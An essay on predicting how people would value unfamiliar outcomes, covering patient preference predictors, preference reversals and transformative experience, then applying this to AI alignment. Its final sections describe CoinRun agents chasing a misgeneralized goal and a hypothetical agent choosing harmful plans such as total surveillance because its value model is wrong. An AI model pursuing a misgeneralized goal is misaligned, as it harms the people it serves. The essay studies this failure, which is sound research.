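Whenever a patient loses the ability to make decisions, families and doctors have to predict how that patient would view an unfamiliar outcome. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old married woman, S, who collapsed at home and suffered severe brain damage from lack of oxygen. Six months later, she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no advance directive, a document recording the treatments a person would want. Her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have chosen.

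S's case is one of the closest practical tests of the value generalization problem. She had never lived in such a condition, her family could not ask her about it, and they could not avoid choosing, since continuing to feed her was also a choice. The usual ethical standard, substituted judgement, is that a surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a claim that acting on the answer is right. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, argue that the standard's moral basis is unsound. The main alternative is to do whatever is best for the patient. This also requires attention to her preferences, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out, so predicting them matters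 under either standard.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers can't settle whether the prediction was right, because the illness might have changed her views. Researchers therefore give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still make decisions, ask what they would want, and compare their answers with the predictions. The accuracy figures measure how well someone can predict these answers, but the answers may differ from how people would judge the condition if they were in it.

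### How well surrogates predict

In one such scenario, people imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. They say whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogate separately predicts their answer. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 predictions. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers.

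Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, the only apparent effect of such discussions is that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know. The discussions may therefore make families more willing to answer without making their answers more accurate.

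In scenarios where the patient is cognitively impaired, surrogates rarely choose less treatment than the patient would want, and when one kind of error is clearly more common, it is choosing more. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It also suggests that some errors occur because the surrogate and the patient feel differently about risk. A husband might know that his wife dreads disability and still choose an operation because he is more willing than she is to gamble on a good result.

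A high score does not show that surrogates can recognise what is distinctive about the patient. Another paper titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. In the table, the last column shows how often a stranger would have been right by always giving the answer that most of the patients gave:

| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
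| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Across these three choices, 67 answers went against the majority, and surrogates predicted only 12 of them. The study also reports kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If patients and surrogates had answered the first question independently, with the same overall shares of yes and no, they would have agreed 95.1% of the time. They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa was (96 − 95.1)/(100 − 95.1), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a fourth scenario, about a different kind of trial, kappa was −0.02, no better than chance. Most of the surrogates' accuracy came from what people have in common, as with digital twins in surveys.

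### Predicting from similar people

If surrogates mostly predict what people in general would want, statistics might predict a patient's wishes equally well. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter these facts into a computer, which would look up what similar people want in similar circumstances. If 90% of them would refuse antibiotics, that would be strong evidence that he would too.

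The data for such a detailed comparison did not exist, so the team tested a single rule for everybody. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she does not want it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so the team counted a hopeful description as a yes and a gloomy one as a no.

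In the same scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Shalowitz and colleagues think both figures exceed 68% because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as comas. A rule with no information about the individual patient matched people who knew the patient well. The surrogates' knowledge may still have been useful, because the two methods may have been wrong about different patients. In that case, combining them might work better than either alone.

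Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the large surveys they proposed, which would record people's background, health, values and relevant experiences along with their choices in hypothetical scenarios. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices, then estimate the probability that a particular patient would want a treatment. Rid and Wendler expected it to work for an "average person", but the choices of a patient with unusual wishes would be harder to predict.

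In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues presented the first version to use machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate on people whose answers it had not learned from, and all three were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

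That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation, since always giving the more common answer might score nearly as high. The survey also asked about a familiar emergency, and a model that learns from those answers has no comparable answers for a treatment invented next year. The cruder rule from 2007 could make a prediction for that treatment, because it considers only the condition the treatment would leave the patient in.

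Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would want resuscitation. A predictor that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time, but following it would mean resuscitating 30 people against their wishes. Another predictor could also score 70% by identifying all 30 refusals but wrongly predicting refusal for 30 of the other patients, who might die as a result. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that wrongly predicting a refusal is the worse error because it can be irreversible. This is a reason for caution in predicting refusals, though too much caution would repeat the surrogates' tendency to overtreat.

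### Learning from one patient's records

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to health questionnaires. The patient could also play a game in which she repeatedly traded one medical outcome against another. Developers could give the most relevant material more weight by training the model on it more times. If the model worked, it might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even if most women her age would not.

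The P4 would also estimate how strong and how certain a preference is, and how much the patient would want her family involved. Earp and colleagues expect it to cover more situations than a survey-based predictor, because the patient's writing may reveal the structure behind her preferences. Predicting her view of an unprecedented outcome requires inferring that structure. But their evidence came from other tasks, such as predicting film ratings and imitating the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers to new questions. As of their 2026 paper, they had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype.

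That paper also cites the roughly 85% accuracy of the interview-based digital twins, but always giving the most common answer would have achieved most of that. Surrogates' pooled accuracy of 68% is well above chance, although the 2024 paper says that it "seems to hover around chance" and that a P4 would therefore need to do only somewhat better. A P4 that scored 70% might add nothing to a simple rule.

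A P4 may also lack suitable data. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that the most relevant data, such as answers to surveys about medical decisions, will be sparse for most people. For example, a patient may have written thousands of emails without ever mentioning feeding tubes.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested what a language model can learn from relevant data. They generated 50 synthetic patients from real choices by people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between two treatments 48 times. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, health limitations and cost to the patient. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy.

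In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 also did better when the treatments differed more obviously. All the new questions recombined the same four attributes, so the test resembles forecasting demand for a new train from known fares and travel times. The test does not show what GPT-4 would do if a treatment raised a new consideration, such as a change in personality.

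The synthetic patients may not have differed much from one another either. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group says the earlier accuracy of about 70% was for average choices and came from homogeneous preference data. They say it is still unclear whether language models can predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ. A model could have scored well by learning that most people prefer longer survival and lower costs.

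P4-DT, a system described in August 2026, learns from a patient's reasoning about varied dilemmas instead of from choices alone. It reached 81.7% accuracy in a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. This is encouraging, but 12 patients are too few to establish how accurate the system is. If its accuracy typically varied by 15 percentage points from one patient to another, the margin of error on the average would be almost 10 points either way, and the true figure could be as low as 72%. That is less than surrogates and the general rule achieved on easy scenarios. And if one patient in ten had very unusual wishes, a group of 12 would have a 28% chance of including no such patient.

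The result is also stronger evidence if the test dilemmas differed from the training ones. A patient who has explained how she weighs survival against paralysis has given a predictor much of what it needs for another dilemma about survival and disability. A harder test would be to train the system on such dilemmas and then ask it how she would judge a treatment that saves her life but erases ten years of memories. The system would have to infer from other things she had said what those memories mean to her.

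### Whose reasons count

Some critics think a prediction from group statistics would fail to respect the patient even if it were accurate. In the pneumonia example, the man's ancestry and doctorate help predict that he would refuse antibiotics, but they are probably not his reasons for refusing. He might refuse because he dreads a life in which he no longer recognises his children. The strictest version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to John, is that a decision made for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have considered.

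One reply is that we don't require surrogates to understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues imagine a grandfather who wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect that wish without understanding it. This reply works well when the patient has stated a wish that covers the situation, but otherwise his family needs to know his reasons to work out what he would have wanted.

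Two patients can make the same choice for different reasons. If one refuses a ventilator because she couldn't speak while using it and the other because of the cost to her family, only the first is likely to accept a new ventilator that lets patients speak but costs twice as much. In this case, knowing the patient's reasons improves the prediction, whether or not respect for the patient also requires considering them.

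Gligorov and Randall, whom Earp and colleagues discuss, make a similar point in terms of theory of mind. They argue that a good predictor has to reconstruct the patient's beliefs, desires and fears about medical matters, and how these relate to one another. Earp and colleagues answer that surrogates know patients intimately and still often predict wrongly. This shows that knowing someone well does not guarantee an accurate account of her reasons, but such an account could still help with prediction.

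Predictions based on group statistics are also wrong more often about some groups of people than others. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority would be wrong about everyone else. Many of those people may belong to particular religious or cultural groups, since some of these groups have systematically different wishes about care at the end of life. Adding religion to the model would help, but the model would then be wrong about members of a religious group who disagree with its usual view. A patient could reasonably object to such a rule even if its average accuracy was high.

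Other critics would let patients decide which evidence is acceptable. Mainz argues that people may care how others work out their wishes as well as whether the answer is right. Someone might accept a prediction based on her medical records but not one based on her social media posts. Earp and colleagues agree that a P4 should respect such limits. They also report that only 21.8% of patients still prioritize involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Many people may therefore accept help from a predictor, though this finding doesn't show which kind they would choose.

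### Quoting the patient instead

The P4 is supposed to satisfy critics of group statistics because it learns from the patient's own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that it would often fail. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should look at that evidence directly. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from its general training, which makes it another form of group prediction. Users might not notice, because the model would give a confident answer either way.

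She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but hid them from her family because she feared their judgment. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably reproduce the view that appears most often in them, but someone who read them with their dates and recipients could see that her mind was changing.

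Marchegiani therefore proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the patient's records and quote relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources. In her example, it finds an email in which Alice says she wouldn't want to live "hooked up to machines" and a message saying she doesn't want to leave her children alone. The family and doctors would then weigh the evidence. She accepts that the retriever would expose more private information than a P4, including other people's messages, and would often give no clear answer.

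Her argument is strongest when the patient has discussed something close to the present decision, and weaker when relevant evidence has to be combined. Alice's messages might show that she values her children's company above everything else, thinks paralysed people can enjoy family life, and fears being unable to communicate. None of these is about what she would want after the crash, but together they support a prediction that depends on whether she would be able to communicate. A retriever could find all three statements and still leave her relatives to make the inference, and they may be no better at it than other surrogates.

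A model could make that inference and quote the statements it relied on. Earp and colleagues describe a P4 explaining its prediction by citing an email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father had been after a stroke. But a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, and Marchegiani points out that nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular message. The family could still use the quotation to judge whether the reason was good, even if they couldn't tell whether the model had used it.

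Neither system would satisfy Annoni, another critic. He holds that respecting autonomy requires a preference the patient has expressed through an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive, and a remark in an email usually falls short of that. Ballantyne and Style, as Earp and colleagues report, suggest a use for the P4 that could meet this requirement. The model would draft an advance directive while the patient can still decide, and she would correct or approve it. Her corrections would also show where the model had misjudged her.

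## Is there always a view to predict?

When a patient corrects a draft of her advance directive, she may be reporting a view she already had or forming one as she reads. If she is forming it, there was no earlier view to predict. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic borrows a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks people's preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, because asking about them helps to create them.

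### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game in a Las Vegas casino, where volunteers played with their own money against a professional dealer. The game used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
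|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw every bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then made a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise had to play it. A player's price affected whether the sale happened but not how much it paid, so naming a false price could hurt the player but not help.

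The results cover 53 completed games by 44 people. For the favourable bets, they were:

| Player chose | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 44 times | 185 times |
| Long shot | 25 times | 230 times |

When players chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 81% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 10% of the time. Players might have inflated their prices because they wanted to keep playing, but that motive would have worked against a reversal when the bets were unfavourable. Even with those bets, players who had chosen the long shot would pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safe bet 76% of the time.

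Lichtenstein and Slovic think reversals happen because people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people who choose between bets pay more attention to the odds. In a later experiment that Slovic describes, replacing cash prizes with things like a dinner for two cut reversals from 41% to 24%. This fits their explanation because such prizes are harder to convert into a price.

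People can keep conflicting preferences even after someone points out the conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600. Yet each time he had bid 400 points for the safe bet and between 500 and 650 for the long shot. Lichtenstein showed him that he would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back to her for 401, leaving him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem but would not lower his price for the long shot to 399, because he thought it was worth more. He still said he would be happier playing the safe bet.

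The student gave much the same answers each time he was asked, so random variation does not explain why his preferences conflict. Repeating the questions, as the digital twin studies did, would have made each preference look stable without revealing the conflict.

Choices and prices can both be biased, so we can't assume that choices show what people really prefer and that the prices are mistakes. Slovic reports that overpricing the long shot caused nearly two thirds of reversals in a 1990 study, but choices are biased towards whichever feature seems most important. In a study of road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing, such as the $55 million cost of the programme that saved more lives, and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Anyone who filled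 in less than $55 million must think the programme is not worth its actual cost. Judged this way, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

If a person's answer depends on how the question is asked, they have several valuations of the outcome and no single *V*(*o*). Their answers may still be easy to predict. Lichtenstein and Slovic's findings let us predict that a player will price the long shot higher, but only if we know the dealer will ask for a price. Wording may also have affected the surrogate studies, which compared a wife's prediction with her husband's answer to one wording of one scenario. If another wording would have changed his answer, some of her errors may be weak evidence of how well she knows him.

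Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by using repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have discovered what they already wanted, or they may have been trained by the penalties to want something consistent. People get no such practice with an outcome that has no precedent.

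### Short questions and partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't reveal values, has proposed a way to describe judgments that people make only when something prompts them. On his account, a person pictures a situation in a simplified mental model with a few features, and judges one version of it better than another. This judgment is a partial preference, because it covers only those features. For example, if the model is about who is deceiving whom, someone who values honesty will judge it worse for a friend to believe a lie.

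People have few partial preferences in mind at any moment. A one-step hypothetical is an event that would bring one to mind, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. The person only has to think about it and doesn't need to answer. Armstrong wants the event to be brief and the first of its kind in the period under study, so that it reveals the person's values while influencing them as little as possible. The event can also raise a question the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe today. She can still apply the mental models of people, animals and rights that she already has.

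Armstrong expects many of these judgments to conflict, because different wordings bring different models to mind. Suppose the man who wants to sell his late mother's piano could send his sister one text message. These invented numbers show how she might judge the sale:

| Message | What it brings to mind | Her judgment of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall I sell Mum's piano?" | Her mother and her childhood | −20 |
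| "Shall I swap the piano nobody plays for a dry roof?" | Damp, cost and an unused object | +10 |
| "Does your daughter need a piano for her lessons?" | Her daughter practising on it | −40 |

A commenter objected that such questions might force people into a choice that they would then stick to for consistency. Armstrong accepted that this would sometimes happen, but he didn't expect the answers to be random. He thinks the pattern of which wordings lead to which answers is informative.

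The brother could still predict his sister's answer to a particular message. He could also predict the range, from −40 to +10. The average, about −17, would be less useful, because she would not give that answer to any of the messages and it hides that one would get her approval. Or he could try to predict what she would say after thinking about her mother, the roof and her daughter together. That judgment would take more into account, but it might not be settled either, as the student's interview shows.

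### Outcomes that teach or change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that people can't know what some outcomes will be worth to them until they live through them. She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can't know what seeing red is like, so she can't know whether it will delight or frighten her.

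Paul thinks someone considering a first child is in the same position. Parenthood is epistemically transformative, meaning that people can learn what it is like only by experiencing it. For most people it is also personally transformative, because it changes what they care about most. To choose rationally based on what parenthood would be like, a person needs to assign it at least a rough value. Paul argues that they cannot justify any such value beforehand, so neither having a child nor remaining childless can be a rational choice on this basis. A cautious rule, such as picking the option with the least bad worst case, doesn't help, because the person would still need to know how bad each worst case is.

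Crooked Timber's *what you cant expect when youre expecting* (2013) argues that asking other parents doesn't solve the problem, because people can't know how parenthood will affect them without the self-knowledge that comes from having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives a related argument by Sarah Moss. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who can't rule out declining one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. This is the reference class problem again. But a forecast can be useful without being knowledge, and 50% may be the best estimate available until she decides about the epidural.

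Paul's argument is about what a person can justifiably believe beforehand, so it doesn't show that there is nothing to predict. She accepts that a guess about parenthood may turn out to be right, and she sets aside cases where the value itself is indeterminate. If she is right, her argument is mainly a reason not to treat people's own forecasts as the correct answer.

Critics also doubt that people know so little about outcomes they haven't experienced. Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. According to the encyclopedia, Paul replied that Harman may already have known what parenthood was like, in which case it was not transformative for her. This reply protects the argument but makes it harder to apply, because an outcome can then be transformative for one person and not for another.

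Zimmerman and Ullman built a model of how people decide about new experiences. In their example, a man finds a yellow fruit shaped like a grape. He has never eaten one, but he has sorted the foods he knows into categories such as fruit and grapes, and has learned that shape predicts taste better than colour does. So he expects it to taste like the green grapes he enjoys, not like green broccoli. If he thinks there is a 95% chance that it is a grape, worth +8 to him, and a 5% chance that it is something worth −2, its expected value is 7.5. An observer who knew his tastes could make the same calculation.

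The model can also include a value for novelty itself, which might lead someone to try a fruit that nobody can describe to them. Zimmerman and Ullman don't claim to have solved Paul's problem. The model provides little basis for a prediction when the person has experienced nothing similar, such as giving up one sense for another.

An outcome that changes people's preferences also raises the question of which preferences should count. Zimmerman and Ullman asked online participants to imagine choosing between five minutes of mildly painful electric shocks and five minutes with a puppy. About 71% would press a button that made them enjoy the puppy more. Only 48% of another group would press a button that made them enjoy the shocks more than the puppy. Someone who cared only about future enjoyment would press either button. Some participants may have disliked any tampering with their preferences,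 since more than a quarter refused even to increase their enjoyment of the puppy. But the lower figure for shocks suggests that some people judge a future experience partly by what they want now.

### What a prediction could aim at

The words "if they met it" in de Font-Reaulx's definition of a valuation don't specify when the person judges the outcome. A prediction could be about their first reaction, their judgment after living with the outcome, or the judgment they would make if they had true beliefs about it. His example of a man who smokes because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health shows how much these judgments can differ.

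Suppose the man values the pleasure of smoking at +10 and serious illness at −100. He thinks smoking gives him a 1% chance of such an illness, but in this invented case the true figure is 50%:

| Target of the prediction | Value of smoking | What the predictor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction | +9 | His aims and his own estimate of the risk |
| Judgment with true beliefs | −40 | His aims and the actual risk |
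| Judgment after living with it | +10 if he stays well, −90 if he falls ill | How his health turns out and whether smoking changes his aims |

The case for predicting a person's first reaction is that it respects his actual wishes. It is his life, and anyone who could replace his wishes with the ones he ought to have could overrule almost anything he wanted by calling him misinformed. A first reaction is also the easiest view to check a prediction against. But it may depend on how someone describes the outcome, and it includes the person's mistakes.

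The case for true beliefs is that the smoker wants his health more than his cigarettes and would stop if he knew the risk. De Font-Reaulx cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who ties what is good for a person to what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. We could partly test the prediction about the smoker by telling him the facts and asking him again. With an unprecedented outcome, the predictor may not know the facts either. And if Paul is right, being fully informed about parenthood would require having a child, which might change the person whose wishes we are trying to predict.

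A person who has lived with an outcome knows what it is like, but the outcome may have changed the standard by which they judge it. A woman who never wanted children may be glad she had one because she now loves the child, even though her earlier reluctance was not a mistake about the facts. It is also dangerous to rely on later approval alone, because a predictor could be right that people would enjoy the shocks after pressing the button, even though about half of them would refuse to press it.

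De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help the man smoke, and leaves the question open. No amount of data about the smoker can settle which target is right, because all the values in the table can be correct at once.

### Where there is a settled view

A valuation is most clearly determinate when the person would give the same verdict, good or bad, under any fair wording and for all these targets. The householder's dislike of a scorpion in her bedroom passes this test. She would judge it bad on her present beliefs, slightly bad even if she learned that it was harmless, and probably no better after a night with it. Only the exact number varies. Her view of an asteroid strike on her city also passes. The scorpion keeper's view is less settled, because he would welcome the animal now but not if he learned that he had misidentified a dangerous species.

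Other valuations may exist before anyone can know them. Whether Miriam will like a fruit she has never tried probably depends mostly on her sense of taste, so there may already be a fact about whether she will like it, even though neither she nor an observer can reliably predict it.

People are less likely to have a single view of an outcome that matters to them in several ways that are hard to compare. In one experiment described by Slovic, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Someone may also have a firm view of parenthood before becoming a parent and an equally firm but opposite one afterwards, so anyone predicting their view has to specify which one they mean.

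The sister may have no settled view of the piano's sale until she thinks about it, and perhaps not even then. Her brother may still be able to predict her view of a closely related outcome, that he sold the piano without asking her. She would probably mind finding that out, whichever message reached her first.

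## What follows for AI systems that can bring about unprecedented outcomes?

The value generalization problem grows with an AI agent's abilities, because the agent can misjudge how a person would value anything it has the power to change. A program that only picks songs could assign absurd values to scorpions and vaccines in its model of a listener without doing harm, because it can't bring about outcomes involving either. As de Font-Reaulx argues, an agent more capable than any human would need accurate valuations even of far-fetched events.

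This is harder when an agent chooses the option with the highest predicted value, because an option can rank first either because the person would like it or because the model's prediction is too high. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 familiar options, whose values its model typically gets wrong by 2 points, with 10 unfamiliar ones, whose values it typically gets wrong by 20. The person would judge each unfamiliar option 10 points worse than any familiar one. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, the agent will still pick an unfamiliar option about nine times in ten, because at least one of the ten usually has a large error in its favour. A more powerful agent has more unfamiliar options to choose from.

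### Catastrophes and mixed outcomes

De Font-Reaulx is nevertheless hopeful about the most alarming cases. He thinks a machine able to infer one value from others should easily work out that people would hate a catastrophe, because it would damage so much that they value. He calls this good news for long-term AI safety.

The claim is plausible for an asteroid strike, but less so for an outcome that serves some of a person's values and damages others. Suppose an AI system could end infectious disease by tracking everyone's movements and isolating carriers. With invented numbers, Miriam's valuations might look like this:

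| Outcome | Effect on her family's health | Effect on her freedom | Total | Observer's total if each effect is up to 20% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | −60 | −50 | −110 | −132 to −88 |
| Tracking that ends infectious disease | +60 | −50 | +10 | −12 to +32 |

The same errors leave the prediction about the asteroid clearly negative, but they can reverse the prediction about the tracking. Miriam's past choices may not settle how she would judge the tracking either. She may have given up a little privacy for a supermarket discount, but she has never had to decide whether to give up all of it to end infectious disease.

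Differences between people can also stay hidden until technology changes. In the discussion below the online post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the post's author contrasts someone who wants to be healthy with someone who wants to preserve a more detailed description of their body. Today both would want much the same treatments. If people could replace their bodies with machinery, the first might be happy to do so and the second might refuse.

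A system built to help people would rarely need to evaluate an asteroid strike, but it would often evaluate plans that do a great deal of good by one measure. If its model of Miriam left out freedom, the tracking would score +60 and might look like the best plan available. De Font-Reaulx's argument covers catastrophes that damage almost everything people value, but it offers less reassurance about a plan that badly damages one thing the model has missed.

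### Armstrong's programme

Stuart Armstrong thinks new situations often force a choice between values that never used to conflict. His *"Generalised" Models* gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia held together, he could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once, and his behaviour might never reveal which mattered most to him. When the country broke up in the 1990s, he had to choose between these loyalties.

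Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when a situation changes so much that familiar concepts no longer fit it. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines value extrapolation, which Armstrong now calls value generalisation, as extending a value to situations outside the training data. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong argues that most failures to make AI systems do what people want are failures of value generalisation, and that researchers probably can't split the problem into smaller ones.

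A rule might require a system to get a person's informed and freely given approval before it acts. In ordinary cases, informing her, not pressuring her and keeping her safe look like separate requirements. But if her house is on fire, a useful warning has to be short and urgent, so it leaves out details and pressures her. To apply the rule in that case, the system has to judge how much she cares about safety compared with a full explanation.

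Armstrong divides the task into three stages. The system has to recognise that a situation is new in a way that affects someone's values, then work out which features of the situation should count, and finally reach a decision and look for faults in it. He thinks this is harder than learning new facts. Scientists can drop a concept that stops being useful, as they dropped the "vital force" once thought to animate living things, but a system told to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering, however much its picture of the world changes.

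*Value generalisation 2*, the second post in the series, contrasts this explicit method with naive generalisation, which applies existing categories unchanged to new cases, and guided generalisation, which relies on people to keep correcting the system. According to the post, language models are good at weighing considerations but can go wrong if the description they start from leaves out what matters.

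The post supports this with a test based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. The post's author told a Claude model that Diogenes was holding a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model treated the fellow as human, and its response never raised the possibility that he was a chicken. This evidence is weak because the test was informal and, as the post accepts, people who had only those features to go on would probably reach the same conclusion. One commenter also pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the bird.

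### What the experiments have shown

The main experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right, avoids monsters and lava, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward during training, much as exercise and saving money both explained why Carla and Dev cycled.

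Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let an agent explore 50 of the changed levels without any reward. Their algorithm compared what it found there with the training levels and produced two hypotheses about the goal, one for each reading. One version of the agent pursued both goals. For another, a person looked at two pictures, one showing success under each hypothesis, and picked the right one. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

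| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Keeps moving right, with no training | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both possible goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person picked | 71.70% |

An agent trained in the ordinary way scored less than four points higher than a policy of blindly moving right, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute even that difference to avoiding obstacles. Their own agent would turn back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They give no score for an agent trained with coins in random places, so it is hard to tell how many of those misses came from the difficulty of the game.

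Another, simpler remedy is to vary the training conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only its rightmost fifth. But developers can vary the coin's position only if they realise that it might change, and they may not anticipate what would change in an unprecedented event.

Armstrong and colleagues' method doesn't require that foresight, but it does require access to the new situation. After the person had picked the goal, the agent practised for 100,000 steps on the changed levels, and no agent can practise on a catastrophe that must never happen. The game also offered only two plausible goals, both simple enough to show in a picture. The experiment therefore supports looking for rival explanations of a record, but provides little evidence of how well this would work on a person's values.

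Outsiders will find it hard to test the wider programme because the algorithm is proprietary and *Value generalisation 2* deliberately leaves out some details of the plan. Armstrong expects the research to make AI systems more capable as well as better at following human values. He favours a company over an academic project partly because a company can keep dangerous results private.

### Criticism of the earlier plan

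Armstrong earlier planned to collect someone's partial preferences and combine them into one utility function over whole histories of the world. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the aim but objects that the plan specifies too many parts by hand. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features they could understand, but much larger models with almost no hand-designed features eventually did better.

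The post also suggests that the first step may hide much of the difficulty. To extract a partial preference, a system has to identify the mental model the person was using, and a system that could do this would already understand people well. The author also doesn't trust people's views about how to combine their preferences. Someone might sincerely endorse a simple principle, such as always minimising pain, that would have terrible results if a powerful system applied it everywhere.

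A commenter replied that developers may not need a special theory of values, because all learning systems have to get better at handling new cases, and one that recognised when its model might not apply could ask for clarification. The author answered that generalising covers several tasks. Predicting more answers of a familiar kind is easier than predicting answers about new situations, and progress on the first doesn't guarantee progress on the second.

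### Knowing and acting

Some people think recent language models have largely solved the problem of understanding what people want. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer. *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a conversation with the researcher known as davidad, includes the thesis that leading models have grasped what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now think most of the work is done, though its title indicates that it disagrees.

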